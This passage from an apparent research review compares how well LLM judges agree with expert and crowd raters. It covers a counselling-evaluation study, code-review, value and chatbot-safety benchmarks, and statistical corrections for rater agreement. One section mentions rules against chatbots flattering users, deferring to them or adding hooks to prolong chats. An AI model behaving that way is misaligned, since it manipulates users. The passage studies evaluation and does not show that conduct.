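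The man in his twenties used change talk when he said he would contact the personnel department, and sustain talk when he said he had no choice but to keep doing as he was told.

The names of the criteria can be misleading. Moyers and colleagues warn against confusing empathy with warmth, sympathy or support, so a counsellor who is kind but never understands the problem should score low on empathy. They also allow a high mark for softening sustain talk when the client never argues against change, as long as the counsellor does nothing to provoke such arguments. The models' prompts described the five marks but included neither explanation.

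Kiuchi and colleagues added the overall score themselves. They asked the models for a "comprehensive evaluation" of the counsellor's attitudes. A 5 requires consistent acceptance and empathy, openness, and an evident belief in the client's strengths. Imposing opinions on the client appears only in the description of the lowest mark. The prompt has no criterion for whether the session helped the client move towards a change, so the score covers less than whether the session was good counselling.

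### How far the models were from the panel

The table gives the average difference, in points, between each model's scores and the experts' average. A positive number means the model scored higher. The last column gives the average size of the gaps across all five scores, ignoring direction.

| LLM judge | Change talk | Sustain talk | Partnership | Empathy | Overall | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
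| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 1.37 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.73 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.53 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 1.93 | 1.21 |

All four models were more lenient than the experts on most criteria, and the gap was by far the largest on the overall score. Leniency varied so much between criteria that it is hard to call it a fixed trait of a model. Opus 4.8, for example, was almost exactly level with the experts on change talk and partnership but more than a point above them on the overall score.

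In the first version of the study, the standard deviation of the experts' scores for any one counsellor was between 0.64 and 0.96, depending on the criterion. On a typical session, Opus 4.8 differed from the panel's average by 0.25 for change talk and 0.21 for partnership, so on those two criteria it was probably closer to the average than most of the individual experts were. On the overall score, even the closest model differed from the panel by more than the usual spread among experts.

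Gemini's partnership scores averaged only 0.46 points higher than the experts', but the typical gap on a single session was 0.92 points. Gemini scored GPT-SMDP 1.18 points higher than the experts did and Claude-SMDP 0.74 points higher, which implies that it scored GPT-minimal about half a point lower than they did. Subtracting a constant from all of Gemini's scores would therefore leave large errors.

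More computation also did little to bring the models' scores closer to the experts'. Kiuchi and colleagues also ran three of the models at lower reasoning settings, which limit how much a model works through a problem before it answers. At the highest settings, Opus 4.8's overall score exceeded the experts' by 1.17 points, up from 0.83, and Gemini's by 1.93, up from 1.70, while GPT-5.5's gap barely changed. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came slightly closer to the experts on softening sustain talk.

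### Consistent models and divided experts

The models' run-to-run reliability, measured as an intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.33 for Opus 4.8 on softening sustain talk to 0.96 for Fable 5 on change talk. On change talk, partnership and empathy, every model's reliability was at least 0.84. The low values were all on softening sustain talk and the overall score. The models gave nearly every session high marks on these two measures, so the low values may reflect the narrow range of scores more than inconsistent scoring.

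A single expert's reliability was much lower, at 0.20 for both change talk and empathy, 0.25 for the overall score, 0.26 for partnership and 0.03 for softening sustain talk. These figures measure agreement between experts, not how consistently each expert would rescore a session, because no expert scored the same session twice.

Nine experts usually scored each session. If their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of roughly 0.7 to 0.75 on every score except softening sustain talk, where it is about 0.2. The average is a reasonable but far from perfect standard for most of the scores. On softening sustain talk, the experts as a group could hardly distinguish between sessions, so a model that ranked the sessions differently would not necessarily be wrong.

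The simulated clients are a likely cause. The experts complained that the clients accepted nearly every suggestion and showed little resistance or mixed feelings, which gave the counsellor few chances to show skill at handling resistance. Evaluators therefore had to choose a mark with almost nothing to judge. Under the manual, raters start from a 3 and move up or down, which may have kept many experts near the middle. But the manual describes a 3 as a counsellor who gives preference to the client's arguments for the status quo, and it allows a high mark when there are no such arguments. On that reading, the models' scores, which were about a point higher, are easy to defend, and "too lenient" is a less justified description of the models here than for any other difference in the table.

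The experts' reliability figures were very different in the first version of the study. There, Kiuchi and colleagues reported 0.90 for partnership and 0.79 for softening sustain talk, and concluded that these two criteria were clear and left little room for personal judgement. Most experts had not scored every session, so many ratings were missing, and the original calculation used whatever pairs of ratings were available. The revision used a method suited to incomplete data, and the figure for softening sustain talk fell from 0.79 to 0.03. Any study in which raters divide up the material could have the same problem.

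### A composite for one counsellor

The composites below are this report's own calculations, not results from the study. Each is the unweighted average of an evaluator's mean marks for GPT-SMDP on the four criteria, excluding the overall score.

| Evaluator | Composite for GPT-SMDP |
|---|---|
| Experts (average of the panel) | 3.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.56 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.02 |
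| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.43 |

Composite scores for the same six sessions, scored with the same rubric, differ by as much as 1.19 points between evaluators on a scale that spans only four points. A developer who required a composite of at least 4 would release the counsellor based on the scores from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but not based on those from the experts or either Claude model.

Lyssn, a company whose software gives clinicians feedback on their sessions, summarises this rubric with one composite that averages partnership and empathy and another that averages the two criteria about change. A plain average of all four criteria is not the usual summary. Lyssn's guide treats 3.5 as fair and 4.0 as good on the partnership and empathy composite. GPT-SMDP would get about 3.2 on that composite from the experts, which is below fair, and about 3.9 from GPT-5.5, which is just below good.

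The composites are more useful for ranking the counsellors. Every evaluator gave GPT-minimal the lowest composite. The experts' composite for it is about 0.8 points lower than for GPT-SMDP and Claude-SMDP, which are nearly tied. A developer deciding only whether to use the long prompt would reach the same conclusion from the experts' scores as from any of the four models' scores.

### The overall score changes the ranking

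That agreement disappears on the overall score. The next table compares the two counsellors built on GPT-4 Turbo. A negative number means the evaluator preferred GPT-SMDP, the one with the long prompt. The models' figures are also newly calculated from the differences Kiuchi and colleagues published.

| Evaluator | Overall score: GPT-minimal minus GPT-SMDP |
|---|---|
| Experts | −0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.19 |
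| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.48 |

Three of the four models put GPT-minimal ahead, unlike the experts and contrary to the models' own composite scores. Opus 4.8's margin is small enough to call a tie, but GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 put GPT-minimal ahead by nearly half a point. Those two models also scored it within a tenth of a point of Claude-SMDP, which all four models ranked first. Gemini ranked the two counsellors in the same order as the experts, but with a gap less than a quarter as large.

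The first version of the study, which used older models as judges, shows the same reversal. This suggests that the half-point difference over six sessions per counsellor is not a fluke of these particular models. The composites in this table are again calculated from the published averages.

| Evaluator | Composite: GPT-minimal | Composite: GPT-SMDP | Overall: GPT-minimal | Overall: GPT-SMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
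| Experts | 2.41 | 3.24 | 2.38 | 3.22 |
| o3 | 3.20 | 3.96 | 4.64 | 3.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.65 | 4.02 | 4.92 | 4.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.68 | 4.36 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Both o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored GPT-minimal lower on the composite and higher overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave every session a 5 overall, so its overall scores cannot be used to compare counsellors. Because the sessions were the same, these results do not show that the reversal would occur with other counsellors or clients, but they make it unlikely that the reversal is specific to the 2026 models.

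The experts' overall scores were within 0.03 points of their composites for both counsellors, which suggests that the experts treated the overall score as a summary of the other four. The models' overall scores for GPT-minimal were more than a point above their composites.

### Did the models reward politeness?

Kiuchi and colleagues think that the models gave higher scores for politeness, clear structure and quick planning, while the experts marked counsellors down for giving advice too early and failing to explore what the client felt. They also think a model tends to score a session highly when it contains nothing obviously bad. This is a plausible explanation for the models' general leniency, and the sessions with GPT-minimal are certainly polite.

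Structure, however, cannot explain the reversal. GPT-SMDP followed a fixed sequence of restatements and questions, which the experts called monotonous. If the models had given much credit for structure, GPT-SMDP should have beaten GPT-minimal on the overall score. Quick planning is a better explanation, since GPT-minimal moved to solutions early. But GPT-SMDP also ended its sessions with a concrete plan, so giving credit for plans would not clearly favour either counsellor.

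Politeness is the best candidate of the three, and the empathy scores can help test it. If a model scores kind words as good counselling, the error should be largest on empathy, especially when the model's prompt lacks the manual's warning about warmth. GPT-5.5 scored GPT-minimal's empathy 1.21 points higher than the experts did, compared with 0.81 for GPT-SMDP, so the gap was slightly larger for the kinder counsellor. But GPT-5.5 still rated GPT-minimal about half a point below GPT-SMDP on empathy, while rating it about half a point above on the overall score. Across all the evaluators, there is only weak evidence that models and experts compared the counsellors differently on empathy. The main statistical test found no significant difference, though a second test, which treated the marks as ordered categories, did find one. A general tendency to overrate politeness would have had a larger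 effect.

There is also evidence that the models could identify the problems the experts complained about. GPT-5.5's written reasons mention formulaic wording and a lack of emotional depth in some sessions that it still scored highly. Gemini marked GPT-minimal down on change talk and partnership for leading with advice. After the scoring, Kiuchi and colleagues asked the models to suggest improvements. The most common suggestion from all four was that the counsellor should reflect the client's unspoken feelings or values before moving on, much as the experts had said. These suggestions came from separate prompts and cannot explain any particular score, but they are evidence that politeness did not simply hide the faults from the models.

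The wording of the overall prompt, which is about attitudes, may explain more. GPT-minimal, whose one-line instruction was to be supportive and encouraging, told the man in his twenties that he had the strength to keep going and that it was cheering for him wholeheartedly. A judge who takes the prompt literally could reasonably find a consistent belief in the client's strengths in those replies, and less of it in GPT-SMDP's restatements. Both groups may have been right if the models rated the attitudes described in the prompt and the experts, whose overall scores closely tracked their composites, rated the quality of the session more broadly.

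This explanation is limited because the same prompt also requires empathic responses, and because Gemini 3.5 Flash was given the same wording as GPT-5.5 and still put GPT-SMDP slightly ahead. Kiuchi and colleagues did not test the explanation by changing the prompt to ask how good the session was as motivational interviewing. With that change, the reversal should shrink or vanish if the explanation is right, but persist if the models reward politeness.

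### One rubric, different conditions

The experts and the models used the same rubric under different conditions. The most important difference is that only the experts could compare the counsellors, because each expert saw all three talking to the same client. A model scored one criterion for one session at a time, without access to the other sessions or its own earlier scores.

Seeing the sessions together could easily have widened the gap between the counsellors in the experts' scores. GPT-minimal's cheerfulness may seem acceptable on its own but shallow beside a counsellor who listens. It is less clear why seeing three sessions together would make the experts stricter with all of them, so this difference explains the disagreement about ranking better than the disagreement about how high the scores were overall.

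Scoring one criterion per call could also help produce the reversal. An expert who has just given a session low marks for partnership and empathy will probably hesitate to give it a 5 overall, whereas a model that scores attitudes in a separate call gives its overall score without those marks. The experts' overall scores could be close to their composites because of carry-over from the earlier marks, and not because the experts judged the session as a whole. Changing these conditions one at a time would test this, for example by asking a model for all five scores in one call or asking some experts for only the overall score.

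The experts had also received no joint training in using the rubric. Raters in such training usually score practice sessions and discuss their differences until they apply the marks in a similar way. Without it, a panel's low reliability may reflect different readings of the rubric as much as real disagreement about counselling. Different readings were possible because Moyers and colleagues say raters must know beforehand which change the counsellor is supposed to work towards, and the prompts given to the models named no such goal. For a client who is unhappy with his supervisor, the goal might be to repair the relationship, complain to the personnel department or cope better with stress, and a remark that counts as change talk for one goal may be irrelevant to another.

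Conditions also differed between the models. Opus 4.8, Gemini and Fable 5 had an instruction to act as an expert counselling supervisor, placed in a separate field that sets a model's role, but GPT-5.5 did not. Fable 5 ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because the research account could not access the model in the usual way at the time. Kiuchi and colleagues acknowledge that Fable 5's results cannot be attributed to the model alone.

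None of these differences easily explains the whole pattern. If scoring one session on one criterion at a time had made the models lenient in general, Opus 4.8 should also have scored change talk and partnership too high, but its scores there matched the panel's. The study therefore gives good evidence that a model's leniency depends on what it is asked to score, but much weaker evidence about why, because the experts and the models also differed in procedure and possibly in how they understood the question.

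The range of sessions is narrow too. Kiuchi and colleagues generated only one session for each pairing of client and counsellor, so they could not tell how much the scores would have changed if the same pair had talked again. The counsellors date from April 2024, and the experts gave the simulated clients an average of 4.65 out of 10 for naturalness. Clients who argued, hesitated or rejected advice would give evaluators far more evidence, especially for scoring softening sustain talk, and might expose faults in GPT-minimal that a model evaluator could not overlook, even on a question about attitudes.

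## How agreement changes with the criterion and the human panel

The language models in Kiuchi and colleagues' study gave scores close to the counselling experts' on some criteria but were far more generous on others. Agreement also varied by criterion in other studies. Models and people tend to agree well when the criterion is whether the output contains something specific, and less well when evaluators must set their own threshold. Agreement also depends on who the human evaluators are.

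### Yes-or-no checks

*SLR-EVAL* (2026) tests AI agents on reviewing design proposals for large open-source software projects such as Linux and Python. Each rubric lists the problems that the project's experts found in a proposal and the changes they settled on. The evaluator decides whether the agent's review contains each item. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judge every item three times, and an item counts as present if at least five of the nine verdicts are positive.

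Two people independently judged 852 criteria from 28 of these reviews and agreed on 89.6 per cent of them (kappa 0.75). Single model verdicts agreed with one of the two people on 89.9 per cent (kappa 0.74), so on this task a model agreed with a person about as well as another person did.

In almost all the remaining disagreements, the panel was stricter than the human reviewers. The nine-verdict panel counted 22.4 per cent of the criteria as met, while one reviewer counted 27.7 per cent and the other 32.3 per cent. In 86 of its 88 disagreements with the more generous reviewer, the panel withheld credit that the reviewer gave. If the composite were the share of criteria met, the same reviews would score 0.22 with the models and 0.32 with that reviewer, despite a kappa of 0.74 between them. Because the disagreements ran almost entirely in one direction, they added up in the composite instead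 of mostly cancelling out. They affected the ranking less. When two agents had reviewed the same proposal, the panel put them in the same order as one reviewer on 12 of 14 proposals and as the other reviewer on 11.

The panel was stricter mostly on criteria where the two people disagreed. It matched them on 95.8 per cent of the 763 criteria on which they agreed. On the 89 where they differed, the published counts imply that it withheld credit 77 times. The judges' prompt may be the reason, since it barred them from inferring anything the review did not state and from giving any credit for partial coverage.

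Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, found the opposite tendency on a scale with a middle mark. Their benchmark puts AI agents in situations where two values conflict, such as care and loyalty, and scores how far the agent's actions express each one. Three psychologists scored 1,080 rubric items from 100 agent runs as 0, 1 or 2. The LLM judge gave the same score on 91.8 per cent of the items. Its most common error was to give full credit (2) where the psychologists gave partial credit (1). The two benchmarks used different judges and tasks, but their results are a reason not to assume that LLM judges are always lenient or always strict, and how the rubric treats partial success may matter more.

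Some studies report even higher agreement, but their figures are harder to interpret. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents follow a user's personal preferences, kappa between the judge and human annotators was 0.89 on single criteria and 0.94 on whether the whole task succeeded. The paper gives no figure for agreement between two people to compare these with. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), kappa between the judge and a human rater was 0.84 to 0.92 on whether an agent had reached each of its subgoals. However, the calculation counted every case the human marked as ambiguous as agreement, although disagreement is most likely in those cases.

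### The same format, different results

A yes-or-no format does not guarantee good agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), evaluators decided whether chatbot replies broke rules meant to prevent unhealthy attachment, such as rules against flattering users or claiming to have a body. In the first check, six people labelled 90 replies, two to each reply. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the judge, Claude Opus 4.6.

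That check pooled all the rules, and some rules had very few replies. A second check used 20 replies for each of nine rules. The table gives kappa for five of the rules and for all nine together.

| Rule against | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and people | Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | GPT-5.4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal information | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Hooks that prolong the chat | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
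| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Deferring to the user | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Imitating human speech | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| All nine rules | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

A claim to have a hobby is visible in the text, but to spot flattery an evaluator has to judge how much praise the user's message deserved. All three models were well below the human level of agreement on flattery, though people agreed with each other on 18 of the 20 replies. People had a fairly consistent idea of when praise goes too far, and the models used a different threshold. Calling a criterion "subjective" can hide this difference because it suggests that people disagree about it too.

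Each rule has only 20 replies, so one changed label moves the human percentage by five points, and small differences between rows mean little. The fall in the pooled figures is easier to trust. GPT-5.4's kappa with people was 0.60 in the first check and 0.44 in the second, which used different replies and an equal number for each rule. A pooled kappa therefore describes a particular mix of criteria and may not hold for another.

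### One set of judges on three criteria

The evidence so far compares criteria across different outputs. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares them on the same outputs, with the same evaluators. Three people independently scored 1,182 AI-written answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and five models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok-4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored the same answers. The table shows average correlations between pairs of evaluators.

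| Criterion | Two people | A model and a person | Two models | Model–person as share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 | 66% |

Because the answers and evaluators stayed the same, the differences must come from the criteria, including their wording and scales. Mukherjee and colleagues call task quality objective, since an evaluator can check whether an answer meets the requirements of the task, and they call the other two criteria subjective. That label is odd for hallucinations, because an answer either contains made-up facts or doesn't, though an evaluator may not know which. The hallucination criterion was a yes-or-no question, so a short scale did not bring the models' scores close to people's here.

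A more useful distinction may be whether evaluators can judge a criterion using only the material they are given. That would fit the good results for software reviews, where the rubric specifies what to look for. It would not explain the results for linguistic acceptability, which a fluent speaker can judge from the text alone. The comparison also included only one objective criterion, task quality, and its five models are now old. Stronger models might narrow the gap on all three criteria.

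The models agreed with one another more than they did with people in all eight languages, but the difference in correlation ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. The pooled figures are therefore a poor guide to how a judge would perform in any one of these languages.

### Why an average of people flatters the judge

He and colleagues held out one rater at a time so that people and models were compared against the same target. The data on Indian languages show why this matters. On task quality, the models' correlation with a single person was 0.418, below the 0.474 between two people, but their correlation with the average of all three people was 0.519. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would suggest that the models had beaten people, even though both model correlations come from the same scores.

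The gain comes from averaging, which cancels part of each rater's individual error. If a judge has a correlation of $r_{JH}$ with each person, people have a correlation of $r_{HH}$ with one another, and the raters' scores are equally spread, the judge's correlation with the average of $k$ people is

$$r_{J,\text{average}} = r_{JH}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r_{HH}}}$$

For task quality this gives

$$0.418 \times \sqrt{\frac{3}{1+2\times 0.474}} = 0.519$$

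The multiplier here is 1.24, compared with 1.32 for linguistic acceptability, where people agree less. Averaging therefore raises a judge's apparent agreement by a larger factor when people agree less with each other.

A fair comparison measures a model and a held-out person against the average of the other two people. By the same formula, this multiplies both correlations by 1.16, giving about 0.49 for a model and 0.55 for a person. The model's correlation is still 88 per cent of the person's.

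A judge can also agree poorly with the average of the human scores, even though the average is an easier target. *PAST-Bench* (2026) tests personal AI agents and uses MiniMax-M2.7 to score open-ended work. Two people scored 48 samples and were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9 per cent of them. The judge was within 0.25 of their average on only 68.8 per cent.

### Human agreement is not a ceiling

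Agreement between people can look like the best a judge could achieve, since nobody can expect a model to agree with people more than they agree with each other. In fact a judge can do better than that. Suppose each person's score is the sum of a view that all the raters share and an error of their own. If the errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between two people equals the share of the variation that comes from the shared view. A judge that reproduced the shared view perfectly would have no error of its own, and its correlation with one person would be

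$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{HH}}$$

For task quality, the maximum is √0.474, or 0.69. The models' agreement of 0.418 is 88 per cent of the human level of 0.474 but 61 per cent of this maximum. For linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the models reached about 35 and 40 per cent of the maximum.

A judge that passes the human level predicts a person's scores better than another person would, but it may still miss some of what the raters share. Combining several verdicts makes the human level easier to pass because errors in the individual verdicts cancel out. The nine-verdict panel in *SLR-EVAL* had a kappa of 0.80 with one reviewer, above the 0.75 between the two human reviewers.

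Mukherjee and colleagues estimated the effect of averaging more of their judges. Two judges were enough to pass the human level on task quality, but even an unlimited number would not reach it on the other two criteria. They measured the gaps as angles, which are easier to read when converted to correlations.

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (estimate) | One held-out person |
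|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The remaining gap on hallucinations is negligible in practice. But the comparison now gives the models an advantage, because it compares an average of many model judges with one person, and an average of several people would also do better than one. Averaging removes errors that differ between judges but not the ones they share, so the gains shrink quickly after the first few judges.

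Agreement between human raters can also be a poor standard for a model judge because of who the raters are. In *PAST-Bench*, both raters had helped write the benchmark and probably understood the rubric in much the same way. Outsiders might have agreed less, which would have made the judge look better by comparison. Dong and colleagues gave their psychologists a practice batch before the real scoring, which may also have raised agreement. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, one psychologist who had helped design the rubric scored 173 replies that three models also scored. This shows the direction in which the models differ from one expert, but not whether a second psychologist would have agreed with the expert or the models.

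### Composites for work by people

Some of the clearest comparisons of composite scores come from studies of human-written material, though their results may not carry over to AI output. In Liu and colleagues' study of conference abstracts, the composite score's ICC with people was 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.50 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.38 for Gemini 3 Pro. All three were well below the ICC of 0.80 among the models.

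These numbers are not directly comparable, because the 0.80 is an ICC(2,k) and the figures for people are one-way, or ICC(1,k). A rough way to compare them is to convert each into the reliability of a single rater:

$$R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)R_k}$$

For the three models this gives 0.80/(3 − 1.60) = 0.57. If the human average and the model count as two raters, Claude's 0.55 becomes 0.38 and Gemini's 0.38 becomes 0.23. The models still agreed better with one another than with people. But part of the difference may come from the reviewers. If one abstract gets two generous reviewers and the next gets two strict ones, a one-way ICC counts that as disagreement. Liu and colleagues do not report how well the two reviewers of an abstract agreed, so it is unclear how much better than 0.55 a model could have done.

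The results for single criteria resemble those for AI output. Each model's ICC with human reviewers was between 0.56 and 0.62 for how clearly an abstract described its results. For the significance of the work, it was between 0.00 and 0.31, even though the models' ICC among themselves was 0.76. Both models and reviewers could check whether an abstract included its results, but reviewers could draw on years in the field to judge significance.

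In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 teams of three to write product proposals. Some teams could use a language model while they collected ideas, others only after they had begun choosing among them, and others throughout or not at all. Four experts and a panel of ten language models scored the proposals. The models' scores correlated moderately with the experts' (0.40 to 0.57), but the models' average composites ranged from 4.53 to 6.14 on a scale of 1 to 7.

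The experts rated teams with early access to AI 0.36 points higher than teams with late access, and late access brought no detectable benefit over working without AI. The model panel's scores showed the benefit of having AI but not the disadvantage of getting it late. A company that relied on the panel would have reached the wrong conclusion about timing, at least by the experts' standard. Every model's scores correlated with the experts' to a fair degree, but a correlation over all the proposals does not test a particular comparison, such as early against late access.

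### Which humans?

Narayanan found that the judge agreed more with experts than with crowdworkers on every criterion. Its correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Narayanan therefore argues that an agreement figure describes a judge and a human panel together. A judge's accuracy on a maths test, by comparison, does not depend on a panel.

Noise in the crowdworkers' scores cannot explain the gap. On coherence, for example, the crowdworkers' average scores had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the experts' averages. A standard correction for noise divides the correlation by the square root of this reliability, which would raise the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers from 0.030 to only 0.033.

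Narayanan tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, as the judge. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06, so a weak model alone does not explain the judge's low agreement with the crowd. The experts' average score had a similarly low correlation with the crowd's, from 0.01 to 0.07.

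The correlation between the crowdworkers' overall scores and the experts' was only 0.07. It should have been higher if the crowdworkers had formed one general impression of each summary and used it for every criterion. Summary length also explained little.

The dataset had 100 articles, each summarised by 16 systems. Differences between systems accounted for 18 to 34 per cent of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1 per cent in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. Differences between articles accounted for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in the crowd's scores, against about 6 per cent by chance. The crowdworkers were consistent about something that all the summaries of an article had in common, so even reliable scores from them would not help a developer choose a summarisation system.

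This is strong evidence that panels can differ greatly, but it doesn't explain why. The difference may be due as much to the experts' second round of rating, when they could see each other's scores, as to their expertise. The judge's prompt also used criteria modelled on an earlier automatic evaluation method rather than the annotators' exact instructions.

Other studies suggest that the choice of human evaluator often has a smaller effect. In *EUDAIMONIA*, two people labelled the same 30 replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 with one and 0.43 with the other, but this gap comes from only four replies. In *SLR-EVAL*, which had far more data, a single model verdict had a kappa of 0.77 with one reviewer and 0.72 with the other. Who applies the rubric probably matters less when it specifies exactly what to look for.

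Agreement also depends on which model is the judge. On the 180 replies in the second *EUDAIMONIA* check, the same people agreed much better with Claude Opus 4.6 than with GPT-5.4. Narayanan's results also show large differences between models when the experts are the standard. A developer can therefore compare judges if the panel and the criterion stay fixed, but cannot assume that a judge's correlation with one panel will hold with another.

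Few datasets can be used to check this. Narayanan examined 13 collections of human scores, and only SummEval, the set of summaries used here, had scores from two separate panels that could be compared item by item. In many of the others, all the ratings are merged or two groups never rated the same outputs.

### What agreement among models shows

Agreement between several models may not be a good reason to trust them. The largest test of such agreement is *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored texts by 32 language models on 100 writing tasks. The three models repeated the scoring at 11 temperature settings, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

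When Song and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the 32 writers, the three judges ranked the writers almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. On individual texts, the average Pearson correlation between two judges was 0.72, and the ICC(2,1), which also counts differences in leniency, was 0.67. Averaging should produce most of this contrast, which Song and colleagues call a paradox. The writers' average scores ranged from 1.22 to 7.77 on a ten-point scale, and averaging over 100 tasks can easily separate writers that far apart. The ranking would have been less stable among writers of similar quality.

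The judges also agreed less about the texts of better writers. Song and colleagues think that judges rely on surface features, such as formatting and a confident tone, which are enough to identify bad writing but not to rank good writing. A simpler explanation is that correlations fall when the texts differ less in quality. The weakest writer, with an average of 1.22, also had some of the lowest agreement between judges, at 0.60. This fits the simpler explanation better, since texts that are nearly all bad differ little in quality.

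The study had no human scores, so it cannot show whether the judges were right when they agreed. Judges can be wrong together. Two of them gave 9.9 and 9.3 out of 10 to an investment pitch for a for-profit school tutoring company in China, praising its format and growth figures, even though a 2021 policy had banned that kind of business.

Agreement among judges is more informative when it is low. If two judges each have a correlation of $r$ with people's scores, their correlation with each other must be at least $2r^2 - 1$. Two judges that both reach 0.9 with people must therefore reach at least 0.62 with each other, and a lower figure means that at least one of them is below 0.9 with people. High agreement between judges does not guarantee agreement with people, since two judges could have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and none with people. The correlation of 0.72 that Song and colleagues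 found between two judges would allow both to have a correlation with people anywhere from zero to 0.93.

Where people have scored the same material, the gap between models' agreement with each other and their agreement with people depends on the criterion. In *SLR-EVAL*, kappa was 0.76 to 0.82 between pairs of judge models and 0.74 between a single verdict and a person. In *iPrefBench*, agreement was 0.91 between two judges and 0.89 between a judge and people. In both cases, agreement among models would have been a fair guide to agreement with people. It would have been badly misleading for linguistic acceptability in the Indian-language data, where the models agreed with each other about as well as people did (0.356 against 0.357) but had a correlation of only 0.207 with people.

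The gap was even wider on a second benchmark that Mukherjee and colleagues used, in which evaluators chose the better of two answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam. Kappa was 0.445 between models and 0.128 between models and people. The benchmark merged the labels of its 15 annotators, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from disagreement among the annotators. Higher agreement among the models wouldn't necessarily mean higher agreement with people, since a rewritten rubric can increase the first without increasing the second.

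## Experiments that change the rubric or the scoring procedure

Researchers can measure how instructions affect scores by keeping the outputs and evaluators the same and changing only the rubric's wording, its scale or the way they ask for scores. Any change in the scores then cannot come from the AI system. In most of these experiments, only the language models received the changed instructions. Any human scores came from people who used the original rubric, so there is much more evidence about how models respond to such changes than about how people do.

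### Scores that move when nothing has changed

LLM judges don't always repeat their own verdicts, so a score that changes under a new rubric might have changed anyway. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured the effects of changing the instructions and of rerunning the judge on the same 500 hard coding and mathematics prompts. The prompts came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers. GPT-4.1 judged answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini under eight sets of instructions, and Yorke ran each set at least twice at a temperature of zero. Yorke had no human verdicts to compare with the results.

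GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 on the benchmark in three runs with the default instructions. But the outcome (win, loss or tie) differed between pairs of these runs for an average of 21.2 per cent of the prompts. From the first run to the second, 56 outcomes moved in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, so the changes almost cancelled out in the score.

To isolate the effect of new instructions, Yorke subtracts this background variation:

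$$\text{excess} = D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA}+D_{BB}}{2}$$

Here $D_{AB}$ is the percentage of outcomes that differ between instructions A and B, while $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ are the percentages that differ when the same instructions are run twice. Instructions that put factual accuracy first changed 26.9 per cent of outcomes compared with the default. Rerunning the default changed 21.2 per cent, and rerunning the accuracy-first instructions changed 19.3 per cent, so the excess is 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3)/2, or about 6.7 percentage points. Run-to-run variation therefore accounts for about three quarters of the 26.9 per cent. The benchmark score fell by only 0.5 points, so it barely reflected either the change of instructions or the run-to-run variation.

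Asking for the verdict alone, without written reasoning, had a much larger effect. It changed 41.6 per cent of outcomes, an excess of 28.2 points, and lowered the benchmark score by 4.1 points. Most of these changes were new ties, and the share of prompts ending in a tie rose from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent. But this version also dropped other instructions, including the one to look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the cause. Only 5.6 per cent of its outcomes changed on a rerun, far fewer than with the default, but without human verdicts nobody can say whether it was more accurate.

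These percentages are probably higher than a typical developer would see. Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, and outcomes changed mostly on prompts where the judge was close to calling a tie.

### Rewording a rubric and changing its standard

A good judge should ignore a rewording of the rubric that keeps its meaning and respond to one that raises or lowers the standard. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether language-model judges do both. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, which served as the rubric, and decided whether the agent had behaved safely.

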